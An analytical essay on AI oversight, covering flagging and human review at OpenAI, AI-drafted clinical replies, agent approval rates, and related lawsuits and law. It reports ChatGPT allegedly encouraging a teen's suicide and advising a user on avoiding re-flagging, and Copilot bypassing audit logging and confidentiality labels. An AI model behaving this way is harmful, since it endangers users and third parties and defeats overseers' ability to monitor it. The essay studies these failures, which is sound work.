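According to The Korea Times, OpenAI's report on teenagers found that in nearly half of the teen conversations where ChatGPT showed a reminder to take a break, the user took one or ended the chat within five minutes. Many conversations end within any given five minutes, so this figure alone doesn't show that the reminder worked. If 45% of similar chats would have ended anyway, the reminder did very little. To measure its effect, OpenAI would need to compare these chats with chats of the same length that had no reminder.

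### What reviewers do with flags

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains that reviewers look at the context of flagged activity that may involve violence, because automated systems can miss intent or nuance. Reviewers can dismiss the flag, escalate it for more detailed review or ban the account, and OpenAI refers some cases to the police. Users can appeal. A count of these decisions would be useful, but it would not show whether reviewers had dismissed the right flags.

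In Polk County, the nearly 500 alerts led to 72 involuntary hospitalisation cases, about one for every seven alerts, under a Florida law that allows compulsory mental-health evaluation. This count does not show how many of the children would have come to harm without intervention. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that a very high proportion of children remember such evaluations as traumatic and damaging.

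Review can also make a false alarm much worse. Lurye describes a 13-year-old in Tennessee who made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans in an online chat with classmates. Gaggle flagged it, and police arrested her before the morning was over. Her mother says that they strip-searched her and that she spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive said that the school hadn't used the product as intended, and a state law did require schools to report any threat of mass violence. Still, a person was involved at every stage after the flag. In Lawrence, school officials say that the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If they are right, many people would accept hundreds of false alarms in exchange, though perhaps not if students were jailed as a result.

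When clinicians use AI drafts, the software stores both the draft and the message they send. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, studied 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital over 16 weeks in 2024. Clinicians could start each reply from the draft or from a blank page, but they couldn't send the draft without reviewing it.

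Clinicians started from the draft in 529 replies (58%). The final text matched more than 10% of the draft on the study's main measure in only 227 of those, a quarter of all replies. Overlap in the other 302 was much higher on a second measure, with a median of 58%, so it is unclear how much of those drafts survived. The median reply took 153 seconds when the clinician kept a substantial part of the draft and 157 seconds when the clinician started from a blank page, a difference that could easily be chance.

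Nobody checked the sent messages for errors, so the results don't support the conclusion of safe use that Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues draw from them. The amount clinicians discarded is mildly reassuring, since people who approve everything without reading wouldn't discard so much. But in the American experiment with planted faults, physicians edited some drafts without removing the dangerous part.

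Lee (2025), in *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality*, argues that use of a draft reply is a poor indicator of its effect on patient care, and examines the drafts themselves. Two physicians assessed 201 drafts from a pilot at an American medical centre, written by GPT-3.5, now a very old model. They found problems with the information in 44.3% of them. Many of these drafts did not address what the patient wanted to know. At least one physician marked 11 (8%) of the 139 drafts answering general messages as plainly wrong.

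The reviewers saw only the patient's message and the draft, so they would have missed any error that could be found only by checking the medical record. None of the assessed drafts had gone to patients, and the medical centre had picked the messages for variety, so 8% isn't an estimate of what patients receive. The physicians who stayed to the end of the pilot voted unanimously against adopting the tool, partly because reviewing its drafts took more mental effort.

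### Why a high approval rate is ambiguous

AI agents often ask the user for permission before they run a command or send an email. The share of requests that users approve is easy to calculate from the logs, and a company might point to a high one as a sign that the agent behaves well. It could equally be a sign that users have stopped reading. In this invented comparison, each user receives 1,000 requests:

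| User and agent | Harmful requests | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate | Harmful requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful user | 50 | 48 | 2 | 95% | 2 |
| User who refuses almost at random | 50 | 3 | 47 | 95% | 47 |
| User who refuses only obvious dangers, with a worse agent | 200 | 48 | 2 | 95% | 152 |

All three logs show 950 approvals. The approval rate depends on how often the agent proposes something harmful, how often the user catches it, and how often the user refuses something harmless, so the rate alone isn't enough to work out all three. A low approval rate is ambiguous too, since it can result from an agent that often proposes harmful actions or a user who often refuses harmless ones.

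The time a user takes over each request is weak evidence of whether they read it. Someone who approves a long command in half a second hasn't read it, but a delay of a minute doesn't show that they did, since they may have been doing something else. The organisation learns more by having an expert examine a sample of the approved actions, which separates the first row from the other two. It can also plant known harmful requests in a safe test environment and count how many the user refuses.

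The approval rate is meaningful only if the log contains every request. If an agent sometimes acts without asking, or the system fails to record an action, the rate can be excellent even when the missing actions harmed users.

### When the log has gaps

In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed gaps in the audit log for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search and summarise a company's emails and files. Copilot sometimes gave him the contents of a file without the log showing that it had accessed the file. Microsoft tells administrators that the system logs Copilot activity automatically once auditing is on.

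In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Korman reports that an ordinary request could leave a gap in the audit log, even by accident. Another researcher, Michael Bargury, had disclosed the problem a year earlier. Microsoft rated it "important" and fixed it by mid-August, but told Korman it had no plans to notify customers.

Korman's company sells security training and monitoring, so it benefits from alarming stories about Microsoft, which has its own interest in fixing problems quietly. But Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) also describes the gap and the fix. Its account is slightly milder. Korman describes an empty log, while this article describes missing details in the records of Copilot's use of files in SharePoint Online, Microsoft's document store. In either case, an administrator couldn't rely on the log to show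 which files Copilot had opened.

Suppose an employee leaves for a competitor and an administrator searches the log to see whether they opened the client list. If the search finds nothing, either the employee never touched the list or Copilot summarised it for them without leaving a log entry, and the administrator can't tell which from the log. A hospital that has to show who accessed a patient's file would have the same problem. Reading the log more carefully wouldn't have revealed the gap, because nothing in it showed that entries were missing. Korman found the gap only because he was deliberately triggering log entries to test one of his company's products, so he knew which ones should have been there.

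In early 2026, a control that should have kept confidential material away from Copilot failed. Organisations can label an email as confidential and set a data loss prevention policy to stop Copilot from processing anything with that label. Willing (2026) reports in *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* that Copilot Chat was summarising such emails anyway, which Microsoft acknowledged in a notice to administrators.

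Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) gives an affected administrator's view and quotes the notice, dated 3 February. A coding error let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Customers first reported it on 21 January, and it isn't clear how long the error had existed before then. The damage may have been limited, since the person who wrote a draft can already see it. But the administrator's settings were correct, and the block on labelled items seems to have worked in every other folder, so a test on an email in the inbox would not have revealed the error.

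The site's author learned of the problem from a reader's comment, although Microsoft's notice listed his organisation as affected. He then sent a confidential message about a fictional "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. Copilot correctly withheld the contents. Microsoft's fix had reached him by then, so his test could not show what Copilot had disclosed in January.

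## Two cases in which a flag did not prevent harm

The gaps in Copilot's log left administrators without information they needed. By contrast, lawsuits against OpenAI allege that its systems detected danger before people died and that the company did too little about it. One concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. The others concern a mass shooting on 10 February 2026 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself.

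A flag protects someone only if every step works: detection, escalation, decision, action, and a follow-up check by the organisation on whether the danger has passed.

Some facts about these cases have been confirmed by public authorities or are accepted by both sides. Other claims rest only on OpenAI's statements, press reports or the plaintiffs' allegations in court.

### Adam Raine

Adam died on 11 April 2025 after months of using ChatGPT, and his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) summarises the original complaint, which alleges that Adam began by asking the chatbot for help with schoolwork, came to depend on it, and received instructions and encouragement for his suicide.

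The family's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with over 50% confidence and 23 with over 90%. Flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. The systems allegedly recognised injuries in earlier photographs but scored Adam's last one, which showed preparations for his suicide, at 0% for self-harm risk. A check that judged the picture alone would have ignored the months of conversation that made its meaning clear.

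These figures may not show what OpenAI knew at the time. The complaint presents them as real-time records, but the passage doesn't explain how the family's lawyers got them. They also appear in the original complaint, which the family filed before OpenAI would normally have had to hand over internal records. Outsiders can use OpenAI's Moderation service, as Le Jeune and colleagues did for their tests, so the lawyers may have scored Adam's messages themselves. If so, the figures would show that OpenAI's tool could detect the danger, but not that anyone at OpenAI could have seen the scores while he was alive.

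The complaint alleges that no action followed the flags. It says OpenAI could send messages to human reviewers, redirect users to safety resources and stop dangerous conversations, but its systems never stopped any of Adam's. The lawyers contrast this with ChatGPT's refusal to supply the full text of a copyrighted book, and allege that OpenAI chose not to use its abilities to intervene in conversations about suicide. If so, nobody considered Adam's case individually because OpenAI had already made a general decision that covered it.

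In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also said in the filing that he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts and other risk factors from several years before he first used it.

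Both accounts of the chats could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one message and say something dangerous in the next. Arshad (2025), in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, reports that the chatbot allegedly offered crisis resources sometimes but often did not. According to LexisNexis, OpenAI says that the complaint quotes the chats selectively and that the company has given the court the full transcripts under seal. Outsiders therefore can't check how many of the flagged messages led to a referral, or what ChatGPT said next.

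A referral to a crisis line also needs follow-up, because the person may not call. The system can at least detect whether they keep talking about suicide, and the alleged rise in flags suggests that Adam did so more and more. More than 100 referrals could therefore be a sign that referrals weren't working.

After the family sued, OpenAI promised stronger safeguards in long conversations and easier access to emergency services, Arshad reports. It has since added protections for teenagers. The Raines want a court to order further changes, including a feature that ends conversations when suicide or self-harm comes up, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide*. Such a feature would have stopped the alleged encouragement, but it would also end conversations with people who were asking for help.

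The case is still open. On 3 February 2026, a San Francisco Superior Court judge joined it with 11 other cases against OpenAI, over the Raines' opposition, and paused them all until a trial judge was assigned (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*). That August, another judge approved a team of lawyers to lead the coordinated cases, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (1 December 2026) describes families who are still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

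### Tumbler Ridge

Both sides accept that OpenAI's automated systems detected Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, eight months before the shooting. One complaint says the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning", according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Global News cites a Mother Jones report that she had discussed attacking a famous shopping mall.

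In this case, a person did review the account. OpenAI's vice president of global policy described the process in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February (O'Leary, 2026). Reviewers had to decide whether the account broke OpenAI's usage policies and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI concluded that the account broke the policies, but says it did not identify "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

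What happened during the review is disputed. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, cites a Wall Street Journal report that employees discussed whether to alert Canadian police. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that two employees who reviewed the account considered the threat credible and recommended contacting the authorities. Complaints filed in September 2026 also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the recommendation.

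Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Chris Lehane, who leads that team, was involved in the original decision, and denied that public relations had played any part. The statements NPR quotes don't settle whether a reviewer recommended calling the police.

OpenAI banned the account and did not notify the police. A ban takes the chatbot away from someone who misuses it but does little to protect the people that person may want to hurt. Canadian and American law allowed OpenAI to disclose personal information to officials in an emergency but did not require it, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026).

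After the ban, she used ChatGPT through a second account. O'Leary says that OpenAI had a system for identifying banned users who return, but that it discovered this account only after the shooter's name became public. According to Global News, Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised her on how to avoid being flagged again.

Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at the school, and injured about 25 other people. Nothing suggests that the victims had any part in her conversations with ChatGPT, so even a perfect guarantee about how answers affect the user would not have covered them. This is an extreme form of the problem that Zhu and Cai raise about people outside a conversation.

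### Apology, new rules and sealed records

In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting law enforcement. The company had by then loosened its referral rules. O'Leary writes that the new criteria recognise that there may be a risk of imminent violence even if the user hasn't discussed a target, means and timing. She says OpenAI would refer the June account if it discovered the account today. She also promises direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the automated systems' thresholds.

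In a letter written 16 days after the shooting, O'Leary says that OpenAI worked with outside experts on the criteria "several months ago", so the new rules may have been in place before the shooting. If they were, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned, found Van Rootselaar's and called the police. The letter doesn't mention such a search. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company did not answer questions about when it made the changes.

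More evidence may come from the courts. On 3 December 2026, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, ordered that most of the redacted text in the complaints become public on 8 December. Infobae reports that only practical instructions for making weapons and one name can stay hidden. Her order adds little about the June 2025 review, but she writes that a "central issue" is how ChatGPT responded to a user who had identified herself as a minor struggling with her mental health. The debate about police referral can obscure that issue.

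The unredacted complaints should show outsiders which messages the plaintiffs rely on, but those messages will be one side's selection. The full chat logs would be better evidence, but the parties have not yet negotiated what to redact from them. The most useful record for judging the decision not to refer would be whatever the reviewers wrote in June 2025, before anyone knew the outcome.

It isn't clear who will obtain those notes. Canadian police said in a March filing that OpenAI was not under investigation, according to CFJC Today's *Court documents reveal confusion around number of shooters in Tumbler Ridge killings* (2026). British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered the company to hand over records, and a coroner plans an inquest. The lawsuits could also reveal the notes, but OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss all 41.

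### Where each chain broke

| Step | Adam Raine | Tumbler Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Systems flagged 377 messages but scored the last photograph at 0% (alleged) | Automated systems detected the first account (established) |
| Escalation | None (alleged) | Staff reviewed the account (established) |
| Decision | None about Adam; OpenAI had chosen not to stop conversations about suicide (alleged) | OpenAI judged its threshold for referral unmet (stated by OpenAI); it overruled reviewers who wanted to tell the police (alleged) |
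| Action | Chatbot directed him to help more than 100 times (stated by OpenAI); systems never stopped a conversation (alleged) | OpenAI banned the account and did not tell the police (established) |
| Follow-up | Flags rose to over 20 a week without intervention (alleged) | OpenAI learned of the second account only after the shooting (stated by OpenAI) |

If the Raines' account is right, a more accurate classifier would have made little difference, because nobody responded to the flags that were raised. OpenAI would have needed a rule that sent repeated flags to a person for review.

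In the Tumbler Ridge case, the account reached human reviewers. If they recommended a referral and someone overruled them, the people who recognised the danger lacked the authority to act on it. If they decided the account did not meet the threshold for referral, either the threshold was too high or they misapplied it. Better training might help reviewers apply the threshold correctly, but it would not stop managers from overruling them.

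Both cases also show that preventing harm depends on every step working. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five steps worked 90% of the time, independently of the others. The whole chain would then work about 59% of the time. A second automated check can catch what the first one missed, but it can't help if nobody decides what to do about a flag.

The flags in both cases served mainly as warnings about a person, and acting on such a warning requires predicting what that person will do. Blocking a dangerous answer doesn't require this prediction. If ChatGPT gave Adam the encouragement that his parents describe, a pre-delivery check could have withheld it without anyone estimating how likely he was to die. The same applies to some of the replies at issue in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits. Withholding those replies wouldn't have removed the danger from someone who already intended harm,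 but it would have kept the chatbot from adding to it.

### Selection and hindsight

The Tumbler Ridge case alone shows that a user can go on to kill people even after a company has detected, reviewed and banned their account. A case can also reveal how a failure happened, whereas a count of banned accounts would have included Van Rootselaar's first account as a success.

Individual cases can't show how often an auditing layer fails. The number of lawsuits doesn't show this either, since one shooting led to 41 of them. NPR found more than 40 suits against AI companies over harms to or by chatbot users before the 30 new Tumbler Ridge complaints were filed in September. Dividing a figure like that by ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users would give a tiny, almost meaningless number.

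The public cases are also a skewed sample. If a reviewer reports an account and the police prevent an attack, there is no attack to sue over, and probably no proof that one would have happened. Many failures stay hidden too. The Raines allege in their complaint that OpenAI's role would have remained unknown if they hadn't searched Adam's devices after his death. The public cases could therefore make the layer look worse or better than it is.

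Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once we know it happened. It is a particular problem when we judge referral thresholds because, unlike the reviewers, we know which flagged user became a killer.

As an invented example, suppose reviewers see 10,000 accounts flagged for violence in a year, and ten of the users will attack someone. A strict rule refers eight of those ten to the police, along with 5% of the others, for a total of about 508 people. A looser rule refers nine of the ten and 20% of the others, or about 2,007 people. The looser rule therefore refers one more attacker, but also roughly 1,500 more people who would have hurt nobody. After an attack by someone whom only the looser rule would have referred, the strict rule looks indefensible, and it is easy to forget that it spared those 1,500 people a police referral.

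The looser rule could still be the right one. Eight people died in Tumbler Ridge, and a careful visit from the police may be a minor burden if it prevents an attack like that. A less careful response could resemble the arrest of the 13-year-old in Tennessee over an offensive joke. It's also unknown what the police would have done with a report in June 2025, or whether reporting would have prevented the attack eight months later.

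O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would refer the account today is therefore weak evidence that the new rules are better. The company knew the outcome when it wrote the statement and was very unlikely to say anything else. Better evidence would be the number of other accounts from the same month that the new rules would refer to the police, and what became of those users.

OpenAI also relies on later knowledge in its defence. According to a second Infobae report, the company says that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that daily use fell from about 30 messages between January and October 2025 to about three from November. The lack of any mention of the school is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the company should have foreseen an attack there. But it is a poor reason for not calling the police, who can assess a dangerous person without knowing the target, and OpenAI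 accepts this in its new criteria. Nobody could have known in June that use would fall.

Hindsight seems to be a weaker excuse in the Raine case. A list of 377 flags makes the pattern look more obvious than it was in December 2024, when there were two or three a week. But the rate rose to more than 20 a week, and software could have detected that rise as it happened, without knowing the outcome.

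The number of other users with a similar pattern is missing. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 1.2 million people a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Reviewing each case for ten minutes would take 200,000 hours a week, or about 5,000 full-time staff. A rule that escalated only accounts with 20 flags in a week would presumably select far fewer people. If it selected a few hundred, failing to review them would be hard to defend, but reviewing several hundred thousand would be much harder. OpenAI could work out how many people the rule would select from its own records, if it kept the flags.

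A fairer test of the Tumbler Ridge decision would be to give experienced threat assessors the June 2025 record without the name or the outcome, mixed in with flagged accounts whose users are not known to have harmed anyone. If most assessors referred that account and few of the others, OpenAI should have recognised the danger at the time. If they referred nearly all of the accounts or nearly none, the evidence that the reviewers made an obvious mistake would be much weaker.

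## Who is responsible when the auditing layer fails

An injured user could seek a remedy from the deploying organisation, the provider, the person who reviewed the answer, or an outside auditor who vouched for the system. The law is clearest about organisations that give their own customers wrong information. It is much less clear about a provider whose systems flag a dangerous user, although the provider may know more and be able to do more.

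### The organisation behind the chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Air Canada's policy didn't allow applications after travel, and the airline refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay him C$812.02, including interest and fees.

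Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot, but the tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it owed its customer a duty of care, carelessly gave him false information, and caused him a loss when he reasonably relied on it. The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the website more than another. GOV.UK Chat's documents also tell users to check answers by following links, and this decision suggests that a link may not be much of a defence.

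The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Air Canada gave it little evidence about the chatbot, so it never had to decide how much checking would count as reasonable care. An airline that could show a measured detection rate and regular sampling might have a better defence, even if one customer got a wrong answer. A parent who relied on GOV.UK Chat hasn't bought anything from the government, which could make a duty of care harder to establish.

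Holding the deploying organisation responsible for errors like these makes practical sense because the organisation chooses the chatbot's sources, knows its own fares or tax rules, and decides whether a person reads drafts before they go out. It can also correct a wrong answer quickly and compensate the customer. But it usually can't retrain the model, and it may not notice when an update changes the model's behaviour.

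### The provider

The provider controls the model's training, and it often runs its own filters and bans accounts. It can also see patterns across many users if it keeps their conversations.

A court can make a provider act quickly. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her former boyfriend's stalking. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes her claim that OpenAI blocked the man's account, restored it the next day and apologised to him for the inconvenience. She says the company called her report about him "extremely serious and troubling" but did nothing. OpenAI says it suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, the judge kept the account blocked and gave OpenAI until 17 April to hand the man's chat logs to her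 lawyers. The order gave her some protection long before a court could decide whether OpenAI owed her money.

Governments can also sue. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight American states each sued OpenAI, alleging that it advertised ChatGPT as safe even though its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the states coordinated their suits and that large passages are identical, so the eight complaints shouldn't count as eight independent assessments. Florida's attorney general had already sued and opened a criminal investigation (Rinkerman, 2026). Such suits can force a company to change its product or its advertising, but the money may go to the state rather than to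 the people who were hurt.

### Reviewers and auditors

A reviewer typically decides one case at a time under rules that somebody else wrote. If an employed reviewer carelessly releases a harmful answer, the employer is usually liable for the damage and has far more money to pay for it. A physician who sends a patient an AI draft, however, personally owes that patient a duty of care, and so may face a malpractice claim or lose their licence over a mistake that the software introduced.

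An outside auditor controls even less. It can refuse to sign a report, but it can't block an answer, and it knows only what it has examined. Users also have trouble suing auditors, because the audited company is normally the client. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), a case about financial accounts, California's Supreme Court held that an auditor owes a general duty of care to its client, not to everyone who relies on the report. Courts elsewhere have disagreed about how far certifiers' duties extend. After the French company PIP sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone, German courts rejected a patient's claim against TÜV Rheinland, which had certified PIP's quality system. A French appeal court found in 2021 that the certifier had been negligent.

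Recent measures on AI auditors do little to change this. Illinois SB 315 provides for outside audits of the large developers of the most capable models. The 2025 text of California's AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state and gives people a way to report auditors' misconduct. Both impose procedures, but neither is meant to compensate injured users. Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, agreeing to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a user can't sue a company for ignoring it. But if a company advertises that it complies and doesn't, a state could treat that as false marketing.

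### Duties of procedure and duties of result

Three other texts come closer to the auditing layer itself.

| Text | Applies from | What it demands | Compensation for an injured user |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Mostly procedure: a design that people can oversee, competent staff, monitoring and logs | None under the Act itself |
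| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | A result: the safety that people are entitled to expect | Yes, for death, injury, and some damage to property or data |
| California SB 243, on companion chatbots | 1 January 2026 | Mostly procedure: a protocol on suicide and self-harm, crisis referrals, and disclosures | Yes, if a violation injured the user |

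Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output, stop them and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deploying organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to monitor the system, and to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July, postponed them.

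The EU AI Act's oversight rules cover only "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess job applicants or decide who can get public benefits. A chatbot that answers general questions will usually fall outside them. Even where the rules apply, an organisation could appoint trained reviewers with full authority who still miss most faulty drafts, as the physicians in the patient-message experiment did. Article 14 says that people must be able to oversee the system "effectively", so a regulator might argue that such an arrangement does not comply. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A user can complain to a regulator and, for some decisions, demand an explanation, but the Act provides no damages. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

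The Product Liability Directive, by contrast, doesn't require the claimant to prove that anyone was careless, only that a defect in the product caused damage. It expressly counts software as a product, including software supplied over the internet. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product didn't meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. A breach of Article 14 could therefore help an injured person win compensation once that article applies.

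The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm but not purely financial loss, so a parent who lost childcare support because of a wrong answer would get no compensation under it. According to its recitals, information is not a product, so a company could argue that its software worked and only the information in one answer was wrong.

California's SB 243 forbids a companion chatbot from engaging with users unless its operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. A user who shows that a violation caused their injury can recover the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus legal costs. A claim under this law might therefore fail if the operator had a proper protocol and the chatbot still said something dangerous. From July 2027, operators must also report how many crisis referrals they issued.

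### Does a flag create a duty to warn?

None of these texts settles the Tumbler Ridge cases, which depend mostly on older negligence law. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI knew from the June 2025 flag that Van Rootselaar was dangerous and should have told the police. British Columbia's government makes the same claim in its own suit (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). OpenAI says it had no duty to tell the police.

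American law doesn't generally require people to protect strangers from someone else's violence, even when they know about the danger. The flag is evidence of what OpenAI knew, but the plaintiffs must also show why that knowledge obliged it to act. One possible basis is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens. Mark Stacey, whose wife died in the shooting, relied on this duty in a filing on 29 October. OpenAI replied on 18 November that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, according to Infobae and Field's *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (2026).

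OpenAI seems to have the stronger argument here. A therapist knows each patient personally, is trained to assess danger, and sees perhaps a few dozen patients a week. A California statute also limits therapists' liability to cases where the patient communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Van Rootselaar reportedly discussed a famous shopping mall and never mentioned the school, so even a therapist might have escaped liability.

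Besides the comparison with therapists, the plaintiffs can point to other special relationships in which California courts recognise a duty, such as between a university and its students. A company that takes on the job of protecting others can also sometimes be liable for doing it badly, and OpenAI had set up a team to review threats. But the company is usually liable only if its carelessness increased the danger or somebody relied on its protection, and nobody in Tumbler Ridge knew that OpenAI was reviewing the account. Reliance may be easier to show in future cases, because OpenAI now says publicly that it notifies the police when conversations show "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", as NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) reports.

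The plaintiffs also allege that ChatGPT made the danger worse. In one complaint, quoted by NPR, they say OpenAI built GPT-4o to "accept, reinforce, and elaborate users' violent thoughts". If this is true, OpenAI did more than fail to warn anyone, and the usual rule about strangers protects it less. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that ChatGPT's replies contributed to the attack, which could be hard because so much else was going on in the shooter's life.

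The choice of country could matter as much as any of this. OpenAI wants courts in British Columbia to hear the cases, and Judge Corley was due to consider that request on 17 December. In a copyright case brought by Canadian news organisations, OpenAI had argued that the United States was a more suitable forum than Ontario. Ontario's Court of Appeal disagreed, according to Oyen Wiggs Green & Mutala's *Goliath v. Goliath* (2026). The two positions may be compatible, since the facts differ, but OpenAI has an interest in moving the shooting cases. Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering at somewhat under C$500,000, and British Columbia's law on fatal accidents mainly compensates families for financial losses, so parents who lost a child could recover very little. But a Californian court might apply some of the same rules, so keeping the cases there wouldn't guarantee a larger award.

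### Product, service or speech

OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT is an online service that keeps changing, and so not a product. In American law, a company can be liable for a defective product even if it wasn't careless, but someone harmed by a service generally has to prove negligence. The Raines rely on product liability. As *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains, they argue that ChatGPT wasn't as safe as an ordinary customer would expect.

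In a case about legal advice, OpenAI said that ChatGPT "is not a 'person,' but a tool", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dismissal Motion Says ChatGPT Is Mere Tool, Not Attorney* (2026). OpenAI can call ChatGPT both a tool and a service without contradiction. But if ChatGPT is neither a professional nor a product, an injured person has to rely on ordinary negligence, and OpenAI denies that it has the duty such a claim requires.

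Its third defence is that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, from the American free-speech group FIRE, explains the best precedent for this view. Two people picked and ate mushrooms that a guidebook had identified as safe, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable because fear of such claims would discourage people from publishing useful information. FIRE expects the same fear to make AI companies restrict answers about topics such as medical problems or household chemicals. An auditing layer tuned mainly to avoid lawsuits could wrongly block a lot of help.

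European law has a similar precedent. In *KRONE-Verlag* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because it printed advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. But both cases were about fixed text written for everyone, whereas a chatbot composes its reply for one person and can respond to signs that the person is in danger. FIRE accepts that chatbots have several functions and that the First Amendment might not treat them all alike.

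The best-known ruling against the free-speech defence comes from a suit by the mother of a teenager who died by suicide after using a companion chatbot. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the suit and said she was "not prepared to hold that [LLM] output is speech", as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* reports. FIRE criticises her analysis as cursory, and the early ruling left open whether such output is speech. The judge also let the product claims continue where they concerned defects in the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

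That distinction applies fairly well to the auditing layer. If a system raises hundreds of self-harm flags and sends none of them to anyone, the fault is arguably in the design, whatever the chatbot wrote. The First Amendment also fits poorly as a defence to the claim that OpenAI should have called the police, because that claim is about what the company failed to do. It fits better where the plaintiffs blame particular replies.

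Similar arguments are under way over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI says chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). One plaintiff replies that free speech doesn't protect the company's conduct (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). On 25 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*) reported that OpenAI had again asked the court to dismiss claims from victims' families and survivors.

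By early December 2026, Corley had not decided whether OpenAI owed a duty to warn, whether ChatGPT is a product, or whether the First Amendment applies. Her 3 December order was about which records should be public. In April, another federal judge let a suit over a murder-suicide continue, but decided only that it could run alongside a related case in state court, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. These rulings do not establish that providers are responsible for acting on flags.

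### Blaming the reviewer

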